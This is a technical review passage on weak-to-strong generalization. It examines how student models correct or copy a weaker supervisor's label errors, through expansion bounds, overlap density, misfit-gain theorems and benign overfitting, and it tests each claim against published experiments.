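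Liu, Dong and Lei trained the student a second time on the examples where it was most confident, with generalized cross-entropy as the loss, and average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased supervisor and balanced student data, selecting confident examples mattered more than the choice of loss. Using all the data instead lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The confident subset contained fewer minority examples, which fits the idea that the labels on those examples were reducing accuracy.

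These experiments use vision models and measure accuracy rather than copied errors. But accuracy on the worst-performing group is a close proxy for copied errors, because a biased supervisor's systematic mistakes should be concentrated in that group. On Waterbirds, the second round of training raised worst-group accuracy by 21% in relative terms.

### Are planted rules too simple?

Planted errors can be unlike human ones, since people don't mislabel every long prompt and no short ones. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalize well, such as random noise, but that these errors are of little use for studying how students learn from human supervisors.

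Planted rules usually apply without exception, while human biases are probably often looser. Suppose that 12% of all labels are wrong. If these are the labels of the longest 12% of prompts, the best prediction of the label on those prompts is the wrong answer, and a student that learns the rule copies every error. If the supervisor instead mislabels a random 40% of the longest 30% of prompts, the error rate is the same, but most labels on long prompts are right, and a student with enough data can correct all the errors. The longest-prompt test therefore overstates how much a student would copy from a supervisor with a looser bias. However, language models learn to predict people's mistakes in pretraining, so human errors may be easy to copy even when they are complicated.

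Errors that nobody planted seem to be of mixed kinds. When Khan and Misri had a second language model label their test items, it disagreed with the original label in 33 cases, and in 16 of those it chose the confusable option that they had used for planting. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines a smaller model trained on a language model's labels for names in text. About 80% of the names that the smaller model missed or marked with the wrong boundaries were in places where the language model had also made an error. For names assigned to the wrong category, the share was 55%. These figures overstate imitation because they include errors that both models made on names that were hard to label, but they suggest that students pick up some kinds of real error more readily than others.

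Experimenters can also plant errors that people have actually made. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a dataset with several versions of the training labels, including three with 15% noise. The first uses one randomly chosen annotator's labels wherever they differ from the final labels, the second uses dissenting labels drawn at random from all the annotators, and the third uses random flips. Training students on these versions could show whether, at a fixed error rate, human errors behave more like noise or more like a rule. But this method can plant only errors on which annotators disagreed. If all the annotators share a misconception, their wrong answer is recorded as correct, and these comparisons can't detect a student that copies it.

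## Does expansion predict which errors are corrected?

Students trained on planted errors mostly ignored random label flips but quickly learned to get the longest prompts wrong. One difference is that an example with a randomly flipped label mostly resembles correctly labeled examples, while a very long prompt mostly resembles other long prompts, whose labels are also wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) formalized this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and tested it on film reviews. In their theory, a student corrects errors if enough mislabeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors and the student treats neighbors alike.

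### How correct neighbors get in the way of copying

The theory works with any symmetric definition of a neighbor. The neighbors of a text might be its paraphrases, or all texts whose internal representations lie within a certain distance of its own. A student is robust at an example if it gives all the example's neighbors the same answer as the example.

The theory looks at one true class at a time, such as all negative reviews. The supervisor labels some examples of the class correctly (the good set) and a share $\alpha$, below one half, incorrectly (the bad set). The data have $(c,q)$-expansion from good to bad if, for every set $U$ of good examples with neighbors $N(U)$,

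$$P(U \mid \text{good}) > q \quad\text{implies}\quad P(N(U) \mid \text{bad}) > c\,P(U \mid \text{good})$$

If $c$ is 0.8, for instance, any half of the good examples must have neighbors among at least 40% of the bad ones. The threshold $q$ exempts small sets. The condition needs to hold only for sets that a student of the given type can produce by being right and robust on exactly those examples.

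Suppose the student classifies a correctly labeled review correctly and is robust there, so it gives the same answer for any mislabeled neighbor. Both reviews belong to the same true class, so this answer corrects the neighbor's label. To copy the error, the student would have to give the two reviews different answers or contradict the correct label on the first.

Let $v$ be the share of good examples on which the student is both right and robust. If $v > q$, the student corrects at least a share $cv$ of the supervisor's errors in that class. In a two-class task, the copied-error rate is therefore at most $1 - cv$. With $c = 0.8$ and $v = 0.9$, the student copies at most 28% of the errors.

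### The correction bound

Calculating $v$ requires correct labels. Lang and colleagues therefore derive a bound that uses the student's disagreement with the weak labels. Write $e$ for the student's error rate in the class, $d$ for its rate of disagreement with the supervisor and $\rho$ for the share of examples where it isn't robust. Then

$$e \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

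Without any assumption about neighbors, we can conclude only that $e \le d + \alpha$, because whenever the student is wrong, either it disagrees with the supervisor or the supervisor is wrong too. Expansion lowers this bound by $\tfrac32 c\alpha$. If the new bound is below $\alpha$, the student must be more accurate than its supervisor.

The bound requires that the threshold $q$ be below $\tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$ and that the student disagree with the weak label or fail to be robust on at most a share $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the examples. The student therefore has to fit the weak labels fairly well. But if the data expand, a student that fits them perfectly can be robust on at most a share $q$ of the good examples, because it corrects none of the supervisor's errors.

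Disagreement here means disagreement over the whole data distribution, so a student that has memorized the wrong labels in its training set can still satisfy the bound if it doesn't repeat those errors on new examples.

Full robustness is a demanding assumption for a language model, because one odd paraphrase that changes the answer violates it. A second version of the theorem allows the student's answer on an example to differ from its answers on a small share $\eta$ of that example's neighbors. If the student's answers on an example and a random neighbor differ 2% of the time on average, then at most 20% of examples can have answers that differ from those of more than 10% of their neighbors. This version requires a stricter form of expansion that doesn't depend on a few rare links between examples.

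### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues used the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half positive and half negative. Their supervisor was a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule labels 6% of the reviews. Among these, it is wrong on 11% of the truly negative ones (class 0) and 33% of the truly positive ones (class 1).

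The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text. Each of five training runs used a different 80% of the labeled reviews for training and the other 20% for early stopping based on the weak labels.

To find a correctly labeled neighbor for a mislabeled review, the experiment used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the review without either keyword. GPT-4 then reworded a sentence to include the keyword that matches the true class. In one example, a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden" is changed to call it a horrible burden. A classifier trained on correct labels checked that the sentiment had stayed the same.

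The expansion constant depends on the worst set that any student of this type could produce, and searching for that set is computationally infeasible. The constant is therefore estimated as the smallest ratio among the five trained students. In the table, the student's disagreement and error are also the worst of the five runs.

| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
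| Measured expansion $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Supervisor's error $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement $d$ | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Simple bound with $\rho = 0$ | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Published bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The simple bound for negative reviews is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.848) = 0.09. The published value of 0.05 comes from a tighter version of the theorem,

$$e \le \frac{d - \alpha(2c'-1) + 2c'\alpha\rho}{1 - 2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}$$

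again with $\rho$ set to zero. For positive reviews, both versions give 0.37.

The bound ranks the two classes correctly. It is below the supervisor's error for negative reviews, where the student improved on the supervisor, and above it for positive reviews, where the student's worst run did not. But only the bound for negative reviews predicts whether the student improves, because an upper bound above the supervisor's error of 0.33 on positive reviews is compatible with any outcome. With $c$ held at 0.497, even a student that got every positive review right would get a bound of 0.44, because it would disagree with a third of the weak labels.

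Averaged over the five runs, accuracy on the labeled positive reviews rose from 67.1% to 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so the student was about as accurate as the rule. On the negative ones it rose from 89.5% to 95.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That is a mean error of 4.5%, which doesn't fit the worst-case error of 0.04 in the table. With that much variation, at least one run must have had an error of 5% or more, so the published bound of 0.05 may not have held in every run.

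### Copied errors in the two classes

Lang and colleagues report error rates and disagreement, which are enough to estimate copied errors in a two-class task. The estimates are rough, because the worst disagreement and the worst error may come from different runs. Per 100 labeled reviews of each class:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors | 11 | 33 |
| Corrected by the student | 9.5 | 13.5 |
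| Copied by the student | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| New errors | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Copied-error rate | 14% | 59% |

So the student did correct errors on the positive reviews, about 41% of them. It just made slightly more new ones.

These figures can also be used to check the inequality behind the theorem, that the student corrects at least a share $cv$ of the errors. If the student is robust wherever it is right, $v$ is about 0.97 for negative reviews and 0.77 for positive ones. The theory then predicts that the student corrects at least 82% of the errors on negative reviews and 38% on positive ones. The estimated shares are 86% and 41%.

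This close match is less impressive than it looks because of how expansion was measured. The measured ratio is the share of mislabeled reviews whose rewritten version the student gets right, divided by the share of correctly labeled reviews it gets right. Multiplying the ratio by $v$ gives the student's accuracy on the rewritten reviews. The match therefore shows that the student was about as accurate on mislabeled reviews as on paraphrases containing the right keyword. That is some evidence of robustness, but it isn't a forecast made before training, because calculating the ratio requires a trained student and the correct labels.

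A second student in the same experiment shows why robustness can't be left out. It was a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is how often each word occurs. Its accuracy on the labeled reviews was identical to the rule's. Lang and colleagues explain that such a student can reproduce the rule by putting all its weight on the two keywords, in which case it corrects none of the rule's errors. But its expansion, measured by the same procedure, would be 1, because it correctly classifies every review with the right keyword. With $\rho = 0$, both versions of the bound would then be negative, which amounts to predicting that the student makes no errors.

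This student isn't robust, because swapping one keyword reverses its answer. So the term that the experimenters set to zero is the one that distinguishes the student that corrects errors from the student that copies them all. For the SentenceBERT student on negative reviews, the tighter bound would stay below the supervisor's error as long as $\rho$ was under about 0.26. On positive reviews, the simple bound's condition allows disagreement and lack of robustness to affect at most 29% of examples in total, and disagreement alone already reaches that limit.

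The test also covers only one dataset and two classes, and a theory with no predictive value would put two classes in the right order half the time. The supervisor was a keyword rule that leaves most reviews unlabeled, unlike a small language model that labels every example. The student's embeddings were fixed, whereas full fine-tuning changes them and might teach a model to separate mislabeled examples from their neighbors. Finally, the test compares whole classes. Lang and colleagues don't report whether the errors the student corrected were the ones whose paraphrases it got right, which would have tested the theory on individual examples.

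### Examples without a weak label

The other 94% of the reviews had no weak label, so there was no error for the student to copy. Lang and colleagues call success on such examples coverage expansion and treat it separately from the correction of wrong labels. It needs its own neighbor condition. Sets of unlabeled examples must have enough neighbors among the correctly labeled ones (with constant $c_1$) and among the mislabeled ones (with constant $c_2$). If the student is robust and $q$ is small, its error on unlabeled examples is at most

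$$\frac{d - c_2\alpha}{c_1 - (c_1+c_2)\alpha}$$

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labeled reviews, $c_1$ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to mislabeled reviews, $c_2$ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Published bound | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Both errors are within their bounds and well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the bounds rank the classes in the wrong order. The wrong order is weak evidence against the theory, because the bound for negative reviews is highly sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Its numerator and denominator are both close to zero, and rounding $d$ to 0.12 could by itself put the bound anywhere between about 0.21 and 0.50. For the same reason, the value of 0.37 is a weak prediction.

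The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% accuracy on the test set, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on correct labels. The bag-of-words student classified every unlabeled review as negative.

In most weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor labels every example, so the part of the theory about coverage matters mainly when someone discards doubtful labels. Shi and colleagues use it to interpret their results on filtered math problems, though they didn't measure expansion. They think filtering helps correction but can hurt coverage.

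### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

Expansion requires correctly labeled neighbors but doesn't specify what they look like. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose that the useful neighbors contain both an easy pattern and a hard one that only the student can use. They call the share of such examples the overlap density. Oh and colleagues later relied on the same combination of patterns in their theory of early stopping.

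One such example in the film-review test would be a review that contains the word "incredible" and also praises the film in subtler ways. The keyword rule labels this review correctly, and the student can learn from it to recognize subtle praise in reviews that the rule mislabels.

Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion theorem to this case. They assume expansion from correctly labeled overlap examples to mislabeled examples that have only the hard pattern. Let $\varepsilon$ be the supervisor's error on hard-only examples, $d_H$ the student's disagreement with the supervisor there, and $d_O$ its disagreement on the correctly labeled overlap examples. The student's error on hard-only examples is then at most

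$$d_H + \varepsilon - 2c\,\varepsilon\,(1 - d_O - \rho)$$

If the supervisor guesses on hard-only examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A robust student that is right everywhere disagrees with half of those labels, so its bound is $1 - c$, which improves on the supervisor only if $c$ is above 0.5. The experiments don't measure $c$.

This account is more specific than expansion alone about where errors remain. The student should correct the supervisor's errors on examples with only the hard pattern, but it should have about the same error rate as the supervisor on examples with only the easy pattern.

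In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, each example had 20 easy and 20 hard features, and the supervisor saw zeros in place of the hard ones. As the student trained on more overlap examples, its accuracy rose most on hard-only test examples. Its accuracy on easy-only examples started below the supervisor's and then caught up. Training on more easy-only or hard-only examples didn't produce the gain. Shin and colleagues built the mechanism into the data, so the simulation shows that it can work but doesn't show that it operates in language models.

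For that they turned to 19 of EleutherAI's language datasets. They used EleutherAI's pair of models but trained only a linear probe on the larger one. No one knows in advance which real examples contain both patterns, so they used a two-step procedure:

1. Classify the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only.
2. Among the rest, classify an example as overlap if its internal representation closely resembles that of some hard-only example, and otherwise as easy-only.

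The procedure found about 660 overlap examples among 5,000 training examples in PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and about 3,850 in a set of Amazon reviews. Within each dataset, the researchers then built training sets of equal size in which the overlap share ranged from 0% to 100%.

Student accuracy generally rose with the overlap share. On some datasets it came close to the strong ceiling, and on others it stayed near or below the supervisor's accuracy. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor results to a shortage of overlap examples or to mistakes in detecting them. That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on the detection procedure.

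A simpler explanation for the rise in accuracy is that raising the overlap share also makes the labels more accurate. Overlap examples replace others, including all those on which the supervisor was least confident, and these are the most likely to have wrong labels. On SciQ, about 1,770 of the 2,600 non-overlap examples were low-confidence. The language-model experiments don't separate the effect of overlap from that of label accuracy, but comparing overlap examples with easy-only examples whose labels are equally accurate could. The experiments also report only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the corrected errors were on hard-only examples, as they were in the simulation.

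### Distance to the nearest correct label

Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement of expansion with a small language model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student. The closest experiment is in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024), which examines how corrections depend on distance.

The supervisor and student were the same model, Llama 3 8B in the main analysis. The supervisor answered each question with solved examples in its prompt, usually 16. The student was trained to give the same answers without the examples, and training changed only a small set of added weights. After ten passes through 100 unlabeled questions per task, the student scored 2.6 to 11.9 points higher on nine tasks than the model did with solved examples in its prompt.

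Jukić and Šnajder then measured how far each wrongly labeled example was from the nearest correctly labeled one in the model's representation. The student corrected errors more often when that distance was short.

This is the best evidence so far that closeness to correct labels matters at a finer level than whole classes. But an example close to many correctly labeled ones is probably also typical and easy, so the model might get it right whatever its neighbors' labels were. The student also has the same pretrained knowledge as the supervisor, which makes the setup closer to a model learning from its own answers than to weak-to-strong training.

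The strong ceiling could help separate these explanations. On examples that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling gets right, the expansion account predicts that the student will copy the supervisor's error less often when the example's paraphrases are correctly labeled. An experimenter could also flip the paraphrases' labels and leave everything else unchanged. If these labels explain the corrections, the student should start to copy errors it used to correct.

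## Does misfit predict the gain, and can it locate errors?

Misfit is how much the trained student's predictions differ from the supervisor's across the whole data distribution. Unlike expansion, it can be measured without correct labels, using only the two models and some unlabeled examples. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove that, under certain assumptions, the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit. If this held for language models, people could put a lower bound on a student's improvement over its supervisor without any correct labels.

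The theorem is about regression, where models predict numbers. Let $f$ be the correct function, $g$ the supervisor's and $s$ the student's, and let $\|\cdot\|^2$ be the average square over the data distribution. Then

$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|g-f\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2$$

If the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

### The projection argument

The student keeps its pretrained network fixed and trains only an output layer, which limits it to a certain class of functions. The theorem assumes that this class is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. It also assumes that the class contains the correct function and that training finds the function in the class closest to the supervisor's. The proof has four steps.

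1. For any three functions, the supervisor's error splits into the student's error, the misfit and a cross term, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the average product over the data:

$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|s-f\|^2 + \|s-g\|^2 + 2\langle f-s,\, s-g\rangle$$

2. Move the student a small step $t$ toward the truth, to $s + t(f-s)$. This function is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so it is still in the class.
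3. The student was already as close to the supervisor as the class allows, so the step can't bring it closer. The squared distance to the supervisor changes by $2t\langle f-s, s-g\rangle + t^2\|f-s\|^2$. For this to be at least zero however small $t$ is, the cross term can't be negative.
4. Dropping the cross term from the first equation gives the theorem.

Rearranged, the first equation is

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2\langle f-s,\, s-g\rangle$$

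This holds for any student and supervisor. The assumptions are needed only to control the sign of the cross term. If the output layer is linear, the student can also move away from the truth while staying in its class, so the cross term is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

Each assumption rules out a way for the student to end up worse than the supervisor. Without convexity, fitting the supervisor may move the student away from the truth. Suppose the correct value is 0, the supervisor predicts 1, and the student can predict only 0 or 1.9. The student picks 1.9 because it is closer to 1 than 0 is, so its squared error is 3.61, compared with 1 for the supervisor.

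If the student can't express the truth, misfit may include correct predictions by the supervisor that the student failed to learn. Li and Cai give an example with three independent coin flips $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's function is $2u+z+v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u+z$, and the misfit is 1. If the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, a gain of −1. If the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, a gain of 3. The unlabeled data and both models are identical in both cases, so no method can determine whether the student improved without correct labels.

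For a linear student, though, the gain is the misfit minus $2\langle f, g-s\rangle$, so we could estimate the gain from the misfit and enough correct labels to estimate the average product $\langle f, g-s\rangle$.

The last assumption, that the student fits the supervisor as closely as its class allows, rules out students that differ from the supervisor because they have hardly learned anything. An untrained student, for example, can have a very large misfit. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, a student trained on too few weak labels does worse than its supervisor for much the same reason, even though it fits every label it has.

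The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor. But if the supervisor's function is in the student's class, the student's best fit is an exact copy of it, so misfit and gain are both zero.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that trains on $n$ weak labels and can only approximate the truth to within a squared distance $\varepsilon$. This version adds error terms that shrink like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the second takes 16 times as many labels. Because the constants in these terms are unspecified, an experiment with a fixed amount of data can't contradict it.

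### Tests with linear output layers

In the first experiments, Charikar and colleagues used a random five-layer network to define the correct answers. They pretrained a two-layer network as the supervisor and an eight-layer network as the student, then trained only the output layers on 100 new tasks. On nearly every task, the gain was about equal to the misfit.

In one version, the student had the same internal representation as the network that defined the answers. This was a weak test of the theorem, because the truth was in the student's function class and the output layer was linear, so only limited data or poor optimization could have made the gain differ from the misfit. The gain also matched the misfit in better tests, where the student had to learn its own representation or where a nonlinear function added after the output layer made the class non-convex.

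The researchers then swapped the two models, so that the better network taught the worse one. The student's error was now higher than the supervisor's by about the size of the misfit, because the supervisor was nearly perfect and almost every departure from it was a mistake.

The roles can also reverse unintentionally. When both networks had much less pretraining data (5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 with 2,000), the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. Training the eight-layer network on the two-layer network's labels again produced a loss. Someone who assumed the larger model was stronger would have mistaken this loss for a gain of the same size.

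The molecular experiments used real data, with MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, as the student and eight much smaller two-layer networks as supervisors. The three tasks were to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fats (Lipop), its solubility in water (ESOL) and the energy released when it enters water (FreeSolv). If the theorem held without error terms, the student's error would be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The table compares this bound with the student's actual error across the eight supervisors, averaged over three splits of the data. The last two columns give rank correlations calculated from the published averages.

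| | Bound | Student's error | Correlation of error with bound | Correlation of error with smaller supervisor size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | −0.89 to 0.49 | 1.39 to 3.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 to 6.76 | 3.84 to 10.45 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The student's error exceeded the bound in all 24 cases, so misfit always overstated the gain. On Lipop the overstatement was small, between 0.04 and 0.17. On ESOL it was between 1.1 and 3.4, and in half of the cases the bound was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the error terms must matter there.

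They suggest using the bound to choose among students trained by different supervisors. Choosing by the bound gave the best student on Lipop and ESOL but not on FreeSolv. Always choosing the student of the largest supervisor would have done equally well on the first two and slightly better on FreeSolv. The bound also includes the supervisor's error, which can't be measured without correct labels, and with those labels one could measure the students' errors directly.

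### From squared error to cross-entropy

Language-model experiments usually train classifiers with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. If $f$, $g$ and $s$ are now probabilities, then on average

$$\text{CE}(f,s) \le \text{CE}(f,g) - \text{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$$

The projection argument carries over only if the student minimizes $\text{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, which is the reverse KL divergence and not the usual training objective.

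Convexity is also a problem, because the average of two logistic output layers is generally not another logistic output layer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore give the student $k$ output layers and average their probabilities using learned weights. This adds an error term to the guarantee that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ in two-class tasks. The guarantee still requires that the student be able to express the truth.

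They tested this with GPT-2 as the supervisor and its three larger versions as students, on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon product reviews. They kept the pretrained networks fixed, gave each student 100 output layers, and trained it ten times from different random starts. All 12 students reached a lower test loss than the supervisor. On all four datasets, larger students had more misfit and a lower loss. On every dataset except BoolQ, accuracy never fell as the students grew.

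The trend supports the theory less than it seems to, because there were only three students per dataset, and larger GPT-2 models have better representations, which could raise the misfit and lower the loss without one predicting the other in general. The gain was also consistently smaller than the misfit, so the results failed the stricter test that it be at least as large. Using more output layers narrowed the difference, but most of the narrowing came well before 100 layers.

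Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the remaining mismatch between gain and misfit to the student's inability to represent the true function. Even students trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. When the researchers scored the supervisor and student against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct answers, gain and misfit matched much better.

This supports their diagnosis, but the gain now measures how much closer the student is to the strong ceiling than the supervisor was. If the ceiling and the supervisor make the same mistake, a student that repeats it counts as correct. Rescoring also makes the failed assumption true by construction, so the test can't show that misfit predicts real improvement.

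### What remains without convexity

Xu and colleagues drop the assumptions that the class is convex and that it contains the truth. They average over repeated training runs, in which both the supervisor and the student vary. For squared error, the gain is then at least the misfit minus

$$2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f-s\|^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s-\bar g_s\|^2}$$

where $\bar g_s$ is the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this particular student. The second factor is zero if the student predicts exactly what that average would. Errors that differ from one supervisor to the next then cancel, while errors that they all share remain.

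This expression limits how negative the cross term can be. The result covers more kinds of student than the projection theorem, but it is harder to use because the first factor is the student's true error. If we knew that error, we could compare it with the supervisor's and wouldn't need misfit.

Xu and colleagues give a linear example in which the second factor vanishes as the student grows. The gain approaches $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the variance of the supervisor's coefficients and $\gamma$ is the number of weak labels divided by the number of input dimensions. But the example lets the random part of the supervisor's coefficients grow with the number of dimensions while the average part stays bounded. In the limit, the supervisor's predictions are almost pure noise, and a student that predicted zero for every input would gain more, the whole of $B$. The example shows that a large student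 can filter out noise, but its supervisor is too noisy to be worth learning from.

To test averaging directly, they also trained several supervisors on separate parts of the data and used their combined predictions as labels for product reviews. Students reached a lower loss than with a single supervisor, mainly because their predictions varied less between runs. Most of the remaining loss was bias, which averaging supervisors of the same kind does little to remove.

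A different bound limits the gain from both sides. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for classifiers

$$\left|\text{KL}(f\,\|\,s) - \text{KL}(f\,\|\,g)\right| \le C\sqrt{\text{KL}(g\,\|\,s)}$$

for some constant $C$. A student that differs little from its supervisor can't be much better or much worse, and one that differs a lot could be either. The bound thus allows misfit to limit the size of the change without determining its direction.

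To test this, Yao and colleagues trained Pythia and GPT-2 students for more epochs on weak labels about which of two replies was less harmful. Accuracy fell toward the supervisor's, as expected if the students were imitating it more closely, but the largest GPT-2 student's accuracy fell below the supervisor's 90.95%. The two-sided bound permits this, but because its constant is unspecified, it would permit almost any result. They also prove that the gain is at least the misfit for regression with a KL-based loss, but they tested this only on synthetic data, where gain and misfit again roughly matched.

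### Disagreement and accuracy in two-class tasks

All these guarantees are about losses, which can fall without the student copying fewer errors. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.36, but the student still repeats the mistake.

For hard verdicts, misfit becomes the disagreement rate, which is one minus agreement. In a two-class task, student and supervisor disagree exactly where the student corrects an error or makes a new one. The gain in accuracy is the number of corrected errors minus the number of new ones, so

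$$\text{gain} = \text{disagreement} - 2 \times \text{new errors}$$

In the example that introduced the four outcomes, the student disagreed with its supervisor on 22% of the test and made 6% new errors, so it gained 10 points. The same 22% is compatible with very different results:

| New errors | Corrected errors | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 15 | 7 | −8 |

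Disagreement alone therefore can't certify an improvement. The student improves only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements.

This is the equation from the first step of the proof, applied to verdicts of 0 and 1. The product $(f-s)(s-g)$ is −1 where the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, and zero everywhere else, so the cross term is minus the rate of new errors. The gain in accuracy therefore can't exceed the disagreement, and equals it only if the student makes no new errors. The theorem makes misfit a lower bound on the gain, but it doesn't rule out new errors here, because hard verdicts aren't a convex class (the average of 0 and 1 is not a verdict).

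Burns and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy often rose as student-supervisor agreement fell, both with larger students and with the confidence loss. Charikar and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the gain scales directly with misfit.

Those experiments fine-tuned whole networks with cross-entropy and scored them by accuracy, so they couldn't have contradicted the theorem. They are relevant to the looser claim that more misfit means more gain, but the evidence for that is mixed. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students imitated the supervisor less but did not become more accurate.

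The film-review test of expansion is a clearer exception. The student disagreed with the keyword rule more than twice as often on positive reviews as on negative ones, but it did worse on the positive ones.

Differences between the students may explain part of the pattern in the 2023 data. A larger pretrained model is more likely to be right when it disagrees with a small supervisor, so disagreement and accuracy can rise together. A student that disagrees more because its training was noisy or too short is not more likely to be right when it disagrees.

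### Which errors remain

Misfit is an average, so it doesn't identify which examples the student corrects. Even measuring misfit on each example doesn't identify them. Suppose the correct value is 0 for two equally common inputs, and the student must predict the same number for both. The student's class of predictors is convex and contains the truth, so the theorem applies in full.

| | Input A | Input B | Average |
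|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's prediction | 2 | 0 | |
| Student's prediction | 1 | 1 | |
| Supervisor's squared error | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference between the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average gain is 1, equal to the misfit. The student differs from the supervisor by the same amount on inputs A and B, but it does better than the supervisor on A and worse on B, where the supervisor was right. The cross term is positive on A and negative on B, and the theorem constrains only its average.

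The projection picture gives some information about which errors remain, but it identifies patterns of error instead of individual examples. In the table, the supervisor's error of (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which the student can express, and (1, −1), which it can't. The student keeps (1, 1), which is the inherited error in Li and Cai's formula for linear students, and drops (1, −1).

The errors a student inherits include errors of omission. If the supervisor ignores something that matters, the student that best fits the labels will ignore it too, even if it could have used it. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) likewise argues that when a teacher's functions lack a relevant factor, that factor never enters the labels, so the student cannot recover it by imitation.

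Burns and colleagues' planted-error experiments fit this picture, though they could have contradicted it. Students barely outperformed linear probes that they could reproduce exactly, mostly ignored random label flips, and lost nearly all of their advantage when the prompt included the supervisor's answer.

The theory's predictions are much less definite when all of a language model's weights are trained. Such a model can express nearly any error, and the projection argument doesn't account for limited data and pretraining, which may keep the model from copying every error. Finding which part of the supervisor's error a given student learns also requires knowing that error, and therefore having correct labels, which misfit was supposed to make unnecessary.

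## Overfitting without harm and the errors both models can represent

A student that can express nearly any error may fit its training labels almost exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new examples without repeating those errors. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Suppose a student has a few strong features, which vary a lot between examples, and a million faint random ones. Each training example has its own combination of faint features, nearly unrelated to any other example's. The student can fit a wrong label by adjusting the weights on that example's combination, which hardly changes its other predictions. If it does this for 1,000 wrong labels, the combined effect on a new example's prediction is random noise, about 3% as large as the change each adjustment makes to the prediction for its own example, since $\sqrt{1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03$.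 An error that follows a strong feature does more damage, because the student uses the weight on that feature for every example.

### Learning from a supervisor close to guessing

According to the misfit theorem, a student gains nothing if it can copy its supervisor exactly and has enough data to do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that with less data, such a student can become almost perfect even if its supervisor is barely better than guessing.

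In their setting, the supervisor trains on $n$ correct labels and then labels $m$ new examples for the student. Both models are linear classifiers that use the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly, a rule Zeinalpour and Najafi also study. The features are Gaussian, and a small group of favored features varies more than the rest. The correct label is the sign of one of the favored features.

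The supervisor has only some of the student's features, and its favored features stand out less than the student's do. The student can therefore represent every error the supervisor makes. Wu and Sahai wanted this property because the result would be much less surprising if the supervisor's errors were equivalent to random label flips for the student.

The theorem expresses all quantities as powers of $n$. The student has $n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ are favored, and the favored ones account for a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variance. The supervisor has its own exponents, marked $w$, and the student trains on $m = n^u$ weak labels. As $n$ grows, the student's test error goes to zero if

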